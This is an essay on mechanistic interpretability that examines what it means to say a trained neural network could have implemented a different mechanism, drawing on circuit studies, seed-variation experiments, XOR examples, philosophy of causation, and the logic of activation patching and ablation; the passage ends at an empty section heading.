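# Could a neural network have implemented a different mechanism? Counterfactual and modal claims in mechanistic interpretability

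## Networks, circuits and training runs

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Developers choose the network's general design and a procedure for adjusting its numbers, but they don't write the computation themselves. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, developers specify how a model learns but not what it learns. Researchers therefore have to take the trained network apart to find out what it learned. The resulting account describes that one network and leaves open whether a network of the same kind could have done the same job by a different mechanism.

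The well-known paper *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". This task is called indirect object identification (IOI). The model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3% of over 100,000 such sentences. Wang and colleagues traced most of this ability to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, which are units that move information from one word to another. Some of these heads detect that a name has occurred twice. Others use that signal to turn attention away from the repeated name, and a last group copies the remaining name to the output.

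Small networks with different architectures can identify indirect objects in different ways. In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Adhikari (2025) trained very small networks from scratch on a simplified version of the task, with six names, a fixed six-token format and only 60 possible sequences. A network with a single head failed, giving each of the two names in the prompt a probability of about one half. A network with two heads in one layer got every sequence right. One head's output points roughly in the direction "correct name plus incorrect name" and the other's roughly in the direction "correct minus incorrect", so the incorrect name largely cancels when the network adds them. Neither head uses the other's result. In a network with two layers of one head each, the later head did depend on the earlier one. Subtracting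 the first layer's output from the signal that steers the second head's attention reduced accuracy by about 100%.

So the toy task has at least two solutions, and both differ from the longer chain in GPT-2 small. This is limited evidence about GPT-2 small itself, because that model learned from ordinary text and has to predict many other things. Adhikari did not test the two-head solution on sentences of varying length or structure, and he leaves open how complicated the task must become before a longer chain is needed.

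### Inside a transformer

A neural network is a long sequence of arithmetic operations. Its weights are the numbers that are adjusted during training and fixed afterward. Its activations are the intermediate results for one input, so they change from input to input. Researchers can read and overwrite both, and much of the evidence about mechanisms comes from overwriting activations and seeing how the output changes.

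GPT-2 small is a transformer, the design behind most current language models. It receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token position a vector, a list of numbers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, but every layer takes its input from it and adds its result back in. If x is the residual stream on entry to a layer, the layer computes

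x′ = x + Attention(x)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

and x″ goes on to the next layer. Unrolling these equations shows that the stream at any depth is the original token vector plus everything that the components so far have added. (The equations leave out a rescaling step, layer normalisation.) At the end the network converts the stream into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities for the next token.

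The attention part of a layer consists of several heads that work in parallel. For each token position a head multiplies the residual stream by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and earlier ones, and turns the matches into attention weights that sum to one:

attention weights = softmax(query · key / √d)

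where d is the length of the query vector. The head then averages the values by these weights, multiplies the average by an output matrix and adds the result to the stream at the current position. To say that a head "attends to" a token means that this token has a large weight. Elhage and colleagues stress that the choice of where to look, which depends on queries and keys, is separable from the choice of what to copy, which depends on the value and output matrices. Two heads can therefore look at the same place and write quite different things.

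The MLP (multilayer perceptron) acts on each position separately. It multiplies the stream's vector by a matrix to get a wider vector, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original width. The entries of the wide vector are the MLP's neurons. Wang and colleagues did not include MLPs in their IOI circuit. In early tests, the model still did the task well after they disabled any single MLP other than the first, but it failed when they disabled all the MLPs after the first. Their account therefore covers the heads but leaves out much of the MLP computation that supports them.

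These parts form a computation graph. Each node is a component, such as a head or an MLP, and each edge runs from a component to a later one that can receive its output. Because all components share the residual stream, a head in the first layer has an edge to every component in every later layer. The full graph is therefore dense, and explaining a behaviour means finding the small part of the graph that matters for it.

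### Features, circuits and algorithms

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally, often as a direction in its activations. Researchers speak of directions because single components are poor units of meaning. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that individual neurons and attention heads respond to several unrelated things. Barez and colleagues add a causal condition to the definition: strengthening or weakening a feature should change the behaviour that goes with it. They also warn that, although researchers have found a direction in the residual stream that steers a language model towards or away from refusing a request, this direction may not be the only or the complete way the model represents refusal.

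A circuit is a subgraph of the computation graph that someone claims produces a given behaviour. The claim depends on the choice of nodes. Wang and colleagues used attention heads at particular token positions, and their circuit includes 1.1% of all head-position pairs; other researchers use features as nodes. A mechanism is broader and consists of the parts, their roles and their organization, at whatever level of detail the speaker chooses. An algorithm is the series of steps alone, without the parts that carry them out. For IOI, the algorithm is to find all the names so far, remove any that occur twice, and output the one left.

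The neuroscientist David Marr drew these distinctions for the study of brains. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) applies his three levels to artificial networks by asking what function the system computes, what series of computations it uses, and what physical substrate carries them out. In GPT-2 small, the function is to predict the name that does not repeat, the computations are the three steps just given, and the substrate is a set of attention heads. However, *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) cautions that neural networks blur the line between computations and substrate.

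Two networks can agree at one of these levels and differ at the next, so "a different mechanism" has no definite meaning until someone fixes the level of description. At the level of exact weights, alternatives are plentiful and uninteresting. Elhage and colleagues note that one could rotate the residual stream, and every matrix that interacts with it, without changing the model's behaviour. Reordering the neurons in an MLP, along with their weights, has no effect either. Counting these as different mechanisms would mean that every network could have had a different one, while counting only the function computed would leave no alternatives among networks that give the same answers. The disputes worth having concern the levels in between. In the IOI circuit, for example, two kinds of head signal that a name has repeated. One kind attends directly to the earlier occurrence, while the other,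 the induction head, produces the signal by a different method.

### Induction heads

Take a text that contains the tokens A B, then other material, then A again. If the text repeats itself, the next token is B. An induction head is an attention head that makes this prediction by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and copying what followed it. It relies on a helper in an earlier layer, and the procedure runs as follows:

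1. While the network processes B, a head in an earlier layer attends to the token just before it and writes into B's residual stream that this token was A.
2. At the second A, the induction head forms a query that matches positions whose preceding token was A. The position of B matches.
3. The induction head attends to B and adds to the residual stream a vector that raises the logit of B.

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains why the arrangement needs two layers. The vectors for B and for the second A have nothing in common at the start, so an earlier layer must first carry information about A to the position of B. Elhage and colleagues accordingly found induction heads only in models with at least two attention layers. They also tested the heads on a repeated sequence of random tokens, where knowledge of ordinary language could not help, and the heads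 still attended to the right positions.

Induction heads are ordinary attention heads whose weights reach this arrangement through training rather than by design. They appear often enough that *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) argues that they play a major role, even in large models, in in-context learning, the use of earlier material in a text to predict later material. But Elhage and colleagues mention a second algorithm, available to models that store each token's position in the residual stream, which uses arithmetic on positions instead of going through the previous token. Such a model could in principle predict the same B by different steps.

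### What fixes a training run

Training starts from random weights. At each step, the procedure measures how badly the network predicts each next token in a batch of text (the loss). The optimizer, the rule for updating weights, then moves every weight slightly in a direction that should reduce the loss. A training run is one execution of this process. The architecture, the data, the optimizer settings and the seed (a number that sets the run's random choices) determine the run, except for tiny irregularities that some hardware adds.

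van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, show what happens when only the seed varies. They took five sizes of Pythia, a family of openly available language models, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and trained each size nine more times with the original code, data and settings. New seeds gave new initial weights and a new arrangement of the text into batches. For a given size, accuracy on standard tests came out much the same, with two outliers among the 410-million-parameter runs. The individual answers agreed less well. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, runs with different seeds settled at about 0.5. Similar scores, then, can hide a fair amount of disagreement about which questions a model gets right.

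Changing either the initial weights or the data order is enough to produce most of the variation between training runs. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, a 2025 paper on training with limited data, five runs of a 300-million-parameter model that differed in both had final losses with a standard deviation of 0.0082.

 Changing the initial weights alone gave 0.0076 in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, and changing the data order alone gave 0.0072.

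Small differences matter so much because each update depends on the weights left by the previous one. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) isolated this effect in *The Butterfly Effect*. They trained a network for a while, made a copy, altered the copy very slightly, and then trained both on identical batches with all other randomness held equal. Early in training, changing a single weight was enough to send the two networks to different solutions. The loss rose along the straight line between the two sets of final weights, which means that the networks sat in separate low-loss regions. The same small change later in training had no such effect. A new seed replaces all the initial weights, so two runs that differ only in seed have no realistic chance of ending with the same weights.

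Networks with different weights could still perform the same computation in another arrangement, as with the shuffled neurons. But changing the seed changes more than the arrangement. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the probabilities that language models trained with different seeds assign to each next token. During training, the models' predictions first converged, then diverged sharply and later slowly converged again, though the smaller models never completed this return. The networks therefore differ in what they compute, but they may still use the same algorithm, because two networks can follow the same steps with slightly different numbers.

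### From one model to the next

Whether a network could have implemented a different mechanism matters in practice because it affects whether findings from one model apply to another, and whether developers could train a mechanism away or replace it. According to *Position* (2026), which calls for more study of training, researchers who find a circuit in GPT-2 small typically do not know whether it exists in the next larger GPT-2 or under another seed. Sometimes only part of a finding carries over. In *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), which studies how models handle ambiguous words, the ability developed in much the same way across seeds of the smallest Pythia model, but the layer that held the most important heads varied. A monitoring tool aimed at a fixed layer could therefore miss those heads in a model trained from another seed. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) reports partly replacing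 a mechanism. Models of 1.7 billion parameters with an extra component for copying text repeated random sequences better than ordinary models did, and at a sequence length of 128 they had 4 induction heads where the ordinary models had 13 to 15. The new component had taken over much of the induction heads' work. To remove an undesirable mechanism this way, developers would need to know whether the ability they want to keep works without it.

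## What "could have been different" can mean

Developers who want to remove a mechanism but keep the ability it supports need an alternative that their training procedure will produce, not just one that is possible in theory. People often confuse this practical question with three others when they discuss what a network "could have done", and evidence that settles one may have no bearing on the rest.

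### Four claims

Suppose researchers have described a mechanism in a trained network. Someone who adds that things could have been different may be making any of these claims:

1. The activation claim: had this activation been different, this model's output would have been different.
2. The description claim: another description fits the same weights.
3. The expressibility claim: other weights in this architecture would solve the task by another mechanism.
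4. The reachability claim: training would have reached such weights, with some probability.

The work of Wang and colleagues on GPT-2 small can illustrate all four claims. The activation claim is that, on a given sentence, a different output from one attention head would have changed the name the model predicts. The description claim is that another account of the same model, with other heads or other roles for them, fits the evidence equally well. The expressibility claim is that GPT-2 small's architecture allows quite different weights that also do the task, perhaps with a solution similar to the two-head one Adhikari found in his toy network. The reachability claim is that OpenAI's training procedure would sometimes have produced such weights.

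The description claim concerns what researchers know. A better experiment could rule out one description without any change to the network's weights. The expressibility and reachability claims concern what the network's architecture and training procedure can produce, and their truth doesn't depend on whether anyone has examined the network.

Confusing uncertainty about a network's mechanism with the possibility that training could have produced a different one leads to mistakes in both directions. Researchers who find two circuits that both seem to explain a behaviour have not shown that training could have produced either one; their tests may have been too weak to tell the right account from a wrong one. Ruling out every rival account of one network shows how that network works, but not whether training with another seed would have produced the same mechanism.

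Any solution that training can reach must be expressible by the architecture, but the architecture may also express solutions that no realistic training run finds. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), interpretability has generally prioritized describing what trained networks have learned, and much work remains on how and why those mechanisms form. The reachability claim depends on understanding how and why they form.

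### Two networks that compute XOR

A small example shows how the four claims differ. XOR, or "exclusive or", outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. Two networks can compute it with the same architecture of two inputs, two hidden units and one output. Each hidden unit applies relu(z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The weights are set by hand.

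Counting network: relu(x + y) − 2 relu(x + y − 1)

Difference network: relu(x − y) + relu(y − x)

The counting network adds up the ones and then subtracts twice the amount by which the total exceeds one. The difference network never forms a total. One of its units measures how far x exceeds y, the other how far y exceeds x, and the output is their sum. Both are right on all four inputs:

| x, y | Counting: hidden units | Counting: output | Difference: hidden units | Difference: output |
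|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 and 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 and 1 | 2 − 2 = 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 |

We now remove one hidden unit at a time by setting it to zero. The correct outputs, in column order, are 0, 1, 1 and 0.

| Removed unit | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, relu(x + y) | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
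| Counting, relu(x + y − 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Difference, relu(x − y) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Difference, relu(y − x) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Every row contains at least one error, even when each output is rounded to the nearer of 0 and 1. Each unit is therefore necessary in its own network, but neither mechanism is necessary for XOR, since the other network computes XOR without it. A researcher who had only the counting network could run every possible ablation on it, find both units necessary, and still have no evidence that the difference network exists.

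The two networks behave differently on some inputs outside the task's four. At (0.5, 0.5) the counting network gives relu(1) − 2 relu(0) = 1, while the difference network gives 0 + 0 = 0. On the square whose corners are the four inputs, the networks agree along all four edges and disagree everywhere inside, most of all at the centre. XOR on zeros and ones doesn't specify outputs for these other points, so both networks succeed at the task. If the task also required an output of 0 at the centre, the counting network would fail.

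Extra inputs don't always separate two mechanisms. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, built a network with feedback loops and a chain without loops whose outputs have exactly the same probabilities at the moment they respond, so no number of trials that only set the input and read that output can tell the two apart. Recording one internal unit gives 20 to 1 odds in favour of the right mechanism after about 17 trials.

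Three of the four claims have a definite answer for the counting network. At the input (1, 1), the output would have been 2 if the second unit had been 0 instead of 1, so the activation claim is true there. For the description claim, one could describe this unit as measuring how far the total exceeds one or as detecting that both inputs are on. The two descriptions agree on the four task inputs, but at (1, 0.5) the unit has the value 0.5, which favours the first. (Many more explanations can remain possible for trained XOR networks.) The difference network shows that the expressibility claim is true. The example gives no information about reachability because nobody trained either network.

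### Contingency relative to a class of training runs

A reachability claim needs a set of training runs over which to count. Let R be the reference class of runs, with its architecture, its data, its optimizer settings and a rule for drawing seeds. Let B be the criterion for success at the task, g the level of description, and M a mechanism described at that level. Then M is contingent relative to these choices if

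0 < P(M | B, R, g) < 1

where P(M | B, R, g) is the share of successful runs in R that end with M. If the probability is 1, M is necessary relative to R. If it is 0, no successful run ends with M, although the architecture may still be able to express it.

Philosophers of biology have debated a similar question, whether evolution would have produced the same species again. Wong, in *Evolutionary Contingency as Non-Trivial Objective Probability*, calls an outcome contingent if its probability lies strictly between 0 and 1 within a stated "modal range", the set of evolutionary scenarios under consideration. Changing the range changes the question and probably the answer. Wong also insists that the probability is objective, meaning that it depends on how evolution behaves and not on what biologists can predict. The same distinction separates the reachability claim from the description claim.

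Suppose a team trains 100 networks that differ only in seed, and 92 learn the task. Of these, 70 use mechanism M and 22 use another mechanism, N. The estimate of P(M) is 70/92, or about 0.76, so M is contingent. Dividing by all 100 runs would give 0.70, but that figure also depends on how often training succeeds. Sampling error alone leaves a range of roughly 0.67 to 0.85 around the 0.76 estimate.

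It is easier to show that a mechanism is contingent than that it is necessary. One reliably identified case of each mechanism is enough to show contingency. But even if all 92 networks had used M, N could plausibly still have a probability of about 3%.

Now suppose the team had also varied the training settings, using weight decay (a penalty on large weights) in half of the runs. With weight decay, 48 of 50 runs succeeded, all by M. Without it, 44 of 50 succeeded, 22 by M and 22 by N. The totals are unchanged, but M looks necessary if R contains only the runs with weight decay, and has a probability of one half if R contains only the runs without it. The figure of 0.76 is correct for the two groups combined but not for either group alone.

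Changing g can affect the probability just as much. If M and N are two ways of carrying out one abstract algorithm, a coarser description counts them as the same, and the probability becomes 92/92. A finer description might split M according to the layer in which a certain head sits, say 40 networks with an early head and 30 with a late one, and the probability of the early version is then 40/92, or about 0.43. At the level of exact weights, all 92 networks differ. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines an "implementation" as the set of circuits that share one interpretation. In these terms, choosing g means deciding which circuits belong to the same set.

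These shifts occur with real networks too. He and colleagues trained 30 small recurrent networks to read a sequence one symbol at a time and report whether the number of ones so far was odd or even. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. The team then used interchange interventions, overwriting a set of hidden units with the values that another input produces and checking whether the output changed to match that input. The smallest set that passed in more than 90% of cases had two units in 10 networks, three in 19 and four in one. The estimated probability of a three-unit solution in this class of runs is therefore 19/30, or 0.63.

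The team did the same for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small and in five models with the same architecture, all trained with one recipe but different seeds. In each of the five, exactly one pair of the 144 heads was enough to carry the answer. GPT-2 small needed three heads. A minimum of two heads therefore looks necessary if R contains only the five runs, and contingent if R also includes GPT-2 small. Under a stricter threshold of 95%, the five models also differed, with some needing two heads and some three. In one language model the number went from two to three and back during the second half of training, so the definition of R should also specify when training stops.

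The number of heads describes a mechanism only coarsely, however. Two models that both need a pair of heads may use the pairs differently, and a third head may only strengthen a computation that another model does with two. These results show that the verdict depends on R and on the criterion for what counts as a circuit, but they don't show that the models follow different algorithms. *FlyHack* (2026), a study of a network whose wiring follows the fly's visual system, found that the circuits that met its criterion varied with how they were represented and with the trained copy of the network. It recommends that mechanistic claims state the model family, intervention, circuit representation and trained solution for which they hold.

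### Possible worlds, interventions and replays

According to the philosopher David Lewis's account of counterfactuals, the best-known one, the sentence "had this activation been different, the output would have been different" is true, roughly, if the output differs in the nearest possible worlds where the activation differs. The nearest worlds are those most similar overall to the actual world. In this case the nearest world is easy to identify. The weights and input stay the same, one activation changes, and the rest of the network is computed from it as usual. Activation patching makes this change.

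Nearness is much less clear for training. A run with one altered initial weight seems nearer to the actual run than one with a new seed, but Kwok and colleagues found that altering one weight early in training can lead a network to a different solution. Even a clear ordering of worlds wouldn't show how often training leads to M. Wong considers grading contingency by nearness and by probability, and prefers probability because it gives degrees.

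In his postscripts to *Causation*, Lewis counts dependence between events as causal only when the events are distinct. A hidden unit's value and the network's later output are distinct, but the unit's value and "the excess of the total over one" are the same event under two descriptions. This matters for the description claim because the second can't then be a further cause of the first, and changing the description doesn't change what causes the output.

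On James Woodward's account of causation, X causes Y, roughly, if some intervention on X would change Y, where an intervention has to affect Y only through X. This explains why overwriting an activation is better evidence for the activation claim than a correlation is. It also explains why an overwrite can mislead if it affects the output by some other route.

Woodward also asks how stable a causal relation is, meaning how far it continues to hold when background conditions change. In the counting network, setting the second unit to zero changes the output only at (1, 1), because the unit is already zero on the other three inputs. The causal relation is real but limited to a quarter of the task. Stability can also be tested across prompts or training runs. A head may matter on every prompt in one model and have no counterpart in a model trained from another seed, so stability across inputs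 does not show that a relation is stable across seeds.

The expressibility claim has its own tradition in the philosophy of mind. Hilary Putnam argued that distinct physical kinds can realize the same mental kind, such as pain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*, his argument implies that the mental kind can't be identical to any one of those physical kinds. Jerry Fodor extended the reasoning to psychology, economics and the other "special sciences". The idea drew much of its appeal from computers. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Multiple Realizability* gives the example of the "copy" operation, which has no single physical process common to all the hardware that can run it.

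XOR is multiply realizable in this sense, since both networks realize it. So is the counting algorithm, since one could swap the two hidden units, or double the weights into a unit and halve the weight out of it, without changing the algorithm. A claim about alternatives therefore has to state g, because multiple realizability holds both between task and algorithm and between algorithm and weights. Sober's *The Multiple Realizability Argument Against Reductionism* criticizes the inference from multiple realizability to the failure of reductionism, but the expressibility claim doesn't depend on that dispute. It requires only that several realizers exist, which doesn't establish how often training finds each one.

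The debate about evolution is a better guide for that. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined rewinding the tape of life and playing it again, and he expected a different result. Beatty (2006), in *Replaying Life's Tape*, found two ideas in this thought experiment. In the unpredictability sense, the same starting point can lead to different outcomes. In the causal-dependence sense, the outcome depends on earlier states, so different starting points lead to different outcomes. For example, whales and fish both lack legs, but whales keep small remnants of a pelvis because their ancestors had four legs. Beatty contrasts this with a marble in a bowl, which rolls to the bottom from anywhere inside the rim, so its final position doesn't show where it started.

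Training runs can show both kinds of contingency, depending on what counts as the start. If the start is the recipe (architecture, data and settings), two seeds that lead to different mechanisms show unpredictability. If the start includes the seed, the run is almost completely determined, and the same results show dependence on the initial weights and the data order. A mechanism that appears from every seed resembles the marble.

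Wong objects that causal dependence alone doesn't make an outcome avoidable, because the earlier event it depends on may itself be bound to happen. The same can be true of neural networks. Suppose that induction heads formed only when the training text contained repeated passages. An experiment that removed the repetition would show that they depend on the data. But ordinary text is full of repetition, so in a reference class where every run uses ordinary text, their probability of forming could still be 1.

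### Matching claims to evidence

Judea Pearl's "ladder" sorts causal questions into three rungs by the evidence they need. The first rung, association, covers whether A goes together with B. The second, intervention, covers whether changing A changes B. The third, counterfactuals, covers whether changing A would have changed B in one particular case. Evidence from a lower rung does not by itself support a claim on a higher one. *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, a 2026 paper by Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, applies the ladder to language models.

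One of its worked examples is a model that refuses harmful requests. If a simple classifier can predict refusal from the activations in some layer, this supports the claim that refusal can be read off there, but the model may not use that information. If replacing those activations changes how often the model refuses, then intervening at that layer affects refusal under the tested conditions, but this doesn't show that researchers have found *the* refusal mechanism. The counterfactual question is what change in the activations would have made the model refuse a particular prompt with which it wrongly complied.

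Joshi and colleagues add a second requirement, identifiability, which means that the evidence has to rule out the other answers. A patching experiment may show that one set of components is sufficient to change a behaviour, even though another set would have worked equally well. Calling the first set "the circuit" implies that it is the only one, which nobody has tested. More patching of the same kind may not help, because the alternatives may all respond to it in the same way. This gap corresponds to the description claim, and it can remain even when the evidence comes from the top of the ladder.

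Their treatment of the top rung seems too strict for claims about a network's own activations. They say that standard patching lacks the causal model needed to infer the hidden factors behind the observed case and hold them fixed, as a counterfactual requires. But a deterministic network with known weights and a known input has no hidden factors, so setting the second unit of the counting network to 0 at (1, 1) fully answers the counterfactual question for that case. Their objection is stronger when the variable is a concept such as honesty, because researchers must then decide which activations make up the concept and which to leave alone.

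In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of claims in 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them. Of 185 claims, 53.5% used language that can be read as belonging to a higher rung than the method. Most of these were one rung too high, typically patching results described with "encodes" or "the circuit". The figure is uncertain. Language models annotated the claims with only moderate agreement, and the figure falls to 47.0% if one excuses conventional phrases. The team also warns that it measures how readers might interpret the wording and does not show that the findings are wrong.

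*Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) makes a related criticism, that "validation is not identification". A high score for a proposed circuit shows that the circuit is consistent with the model. Concluding that the circuit causes the behaviour also requires assuming, for instance, that it includes all the causal pathways and that patching doesn't activate a parallel pathway that is normally inactive. Lin and Liu report that none of 30 papers had a section devoted to such assumptions. The coders worked from titles and abstracts, which don't reliably show what sections a paper has, but a smaller audit that searched the main text of ten papers also found none.

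Neither paper contains much about the expressibility and reachability claims. Joshi and colleagues do list a "model counterfactual", which concerns whether the same input would have produced a different output if the weights had encoded different knowledge. But this compares outputs, and a network with a different mechanism may give the same output, as the two XOR networks do.

Researchers can still apply the ladder to training by treating the seed, the data and the optimizer settings as causes and the mechanism as the effect. A survey of finished models might find that a mechanism is associated with a certain kind of data. Training new networks with and without that data would test whether the data makes a difference on average. Repeating one run with the same seed but altered data would test whether that particular network would have turned out differently. Researchers can run this last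 test directly because training is almost deterministic once the seed is fixed.

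## What ablation and patching show about necessity

Most experiments behind published circuits test the activation claim by overwriting activations in one trained network. Researchers often call a component "necessary" based on the results, but the meaning of that word depends on what they replaced the activation with and how the rest of the network responded.

### Ways to remove a component

Ablation removes a component's contribution by replacing its output with another value, which in zero ablation is zero. Wang and colleagues decided against zero ablation in their IOI study because zero is an arbitrary value. Later components may rely on a head's average output as a constant, and zeroing the head removes that constant along with the information. Wang and colleagues also found that zero ablation gave noisy results in practice.

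They used mean ablation instead, which replaces an activation with its average over a reference set of inputs. Each reference sentence had three unrelated names, with none repeated. They averaged only over sentences built from the same template, so that each position had the same grammatical role. If a head outputs a name, its average still indicates that the output is a name, but no longer indicates which one.

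An average activation can be a value that the network never produces. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, repeats an example from Neel Nanda in which the joint activations of two neurons lie on a circle. Their mean is the circle's centre, a value the pair never takes. Resampling ablation avoids this particular problem by copying the component's value from another input.

The usual measure of the effect is a change in logit difference. For the IOI sentence about Mary and John,

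LD = logit(Mary) − logit(John)

effect of an ablation = LD in the normal run − LD in the ablated run

GPT-2 small has an average logit difference of 3.56 on this task, and a difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer this measure because components add their outputs to the residual stream, so a component can shift the logit difference by a fixed amount. In contrast, adding 2 to a logit can raise the token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. The logit difference is also unaffected by components that raise both names' logits equally. However, it can change because the wrong name's logit fell, which may happen when an intervention damages the model, so it helps to check the two logits separately.

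### Two directions of patching

Activation patching uses a pair of prompts, such as "The Colosseum is in" (clean) and "The Louvre is in" (corrupted). In noising, a researcher copies an activation from the corrupted run into the clean run. This is resampling ablation with a carefully chosen source. If the model stops answering "Rome", the clean value of that activation was necessary to maintain the answer. In denoising, the researcher copies an activation from the clean run into the corrupted run. If the model then answers "Rome", the clean value was sufficient to restore that answer.

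The two directions of patching are not symmetric. Heimersheim and Nanda show this with two components, A and B, that feed a third, C. Suppose A and B are both 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, and the behaviour is correct when C is 1.

| Connection | Patch to A alone | C becomes | Verdict on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| C = A AND B | Corrupt A in a clean run | 0 AND 1 = 0 | Output breaks: found |
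| C = A AND B | Restore A in a corrupted run | 1 AND 0 = 0 | Output stays broken: missed |
| C = A OR B | Corrupt A in a clean run | 0 OR 1 = 1 | Output survives: missed |
| C = A OR B | Restore A in a corrupted run | 1 OR 0 = 1 | Output returns: found |

The results for B are the same. Someone who only corrupts clean runs will conclude that neither half of an OR pair matters, and someone who only restores corrupted runs will conclude the same about an AND pair. Heimersheim and Nanda expect both arrangements in real transformers, with AND where a later head depends on an earlier one and OR where parallel heads can do the same job.

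A component can also be sufficient in this sense without being all the model needs. In another of their invented examples, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together by raising the logit of "Prize". Restoring only the neuron's clean value in a corrupted run brings "Prize" back, because that value already contains the result of everything upstream, including the head, without which the neuron could not have reached it. Denoising therefore finds a cross-section of the circuit, and a researcher who mistook it for the whole circuit would leave out the head.

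The results of both tests depend on the pair of prompts. With "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of", patching can find components whose activations depend on which person the prompt names. It would miss a component that encodes that the answer should be a country, even if the model needs that component to answer correctly, because the component's activation is the same in both runs and copying it changes nothing.

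### How much of a group is necessary

Researchers also ablate whole groups of components at once. The interpretability company Goodfire reported that Qwen3-32B answers a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar", but answers "Simba" after 18 particular neurons are removed. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers made little difference. In the preprint *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asks how much of such a group the change depends on. Yavuz selected groups of 12 MLP neurons in smaller models, with 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters. A group of 12 has only 2¹² = 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz could test every one.

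In the first experiment, Qwen3-0.6B answered ten questions about capital cities, each with two options. The experiment measured the margin, which is the logit of the correct option minus that of the other. Setting the 12 chosen neurons to zero cut the margin by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The chosen neurons' combined effect was almost exactly the sum of their separate effects. It also carried over to rephrased questions and to ten new ones, where the margin fell by 24%.

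These results give less support than they normally would to the claim that these neurons help the model recall capitals, because the margin changed by 1% or less when Yavuz replaced their values with those from other capital questions. The neurons hardly varied from question to question. Their typical deviation from their own average was 0.12, while their typical size was 2.53. Zeroing them had removed a nearly constant signal that the model's answers rely on, and nothing suggested that it had removed information specific to Paris. The answer depends on these neurons staying near their usual values, which is a much less interesting kind of necessity than the random control seemed to establish.

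The second experiment used two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" To answer correctly, a model has to get from the film to Simba, the intermediate or "bridge" answer, and then from Simba to Scar. Yavuz ran the model on the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"), copied the activations of 12 neurons at the last token, and patched them into the full question. The answer counted as flipped if the bridge answer then had a higher logit than the right answer.

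| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions the model could answer well enough to test | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Flipped by patching all 12 neurons | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Flipped by patching 12 random neurons | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Smallest subset that flips the answer: range | 1 to 6 | 1 to 8 | 1 to 7 |
| Smallest subset that flips the answer: median | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Flipped questions with two disjoint subsets that each flip the answer | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

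So the full group was rarely needed, and in 17 of the 28 flipped questions two sets of neurons with no member in common could each produce the change. The 12 neurons are therefore not a single indispensable unit for producing the bridge answer. The experiment does not show that the models have two independent routes to the right answer, because Yavuz disturbed a run that would have ended correctly, as in noising. The two sets are two places where the right answer can be broken, like A and B in the AND circuit.

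Whether a group of neurons looks unique also depends on how close the model was to giving another answer. Disjoint subsets existed for 13 of the 15 flipped questions where the original margin was below 4 logits, but for only 4 of the 13 where it was higher. Yavuz chose this cut-off after seeing some of the data. The pattern is partly arithmetic, because the neurons' effects roughly add up. A small margin takes few neurons to overturn, which leaves enough others to do the same.

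Some of the effect was general disruption. Patching the same neurons with values from an unrelated two-step question, which contain nothing about Simba, still removed 85% to 92% of the margin. But the neurons selected for one question removed only 9% to 18% of the margin on the other questions, so they were not all-purpose like the ones in the capitals experiment.

These pilot results have important limits. Each smallest subset is the smallest among 12 neurons that Yavuz picked mostly for their individual strength, so neurons that matter only in combination may be missing. Yavuz intervened only on the last token and used a single random group as the control for each question. Yavuz also identified the disjoint subsets by their logits and did not check what the models would then write.

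### Causes that single ablations miss

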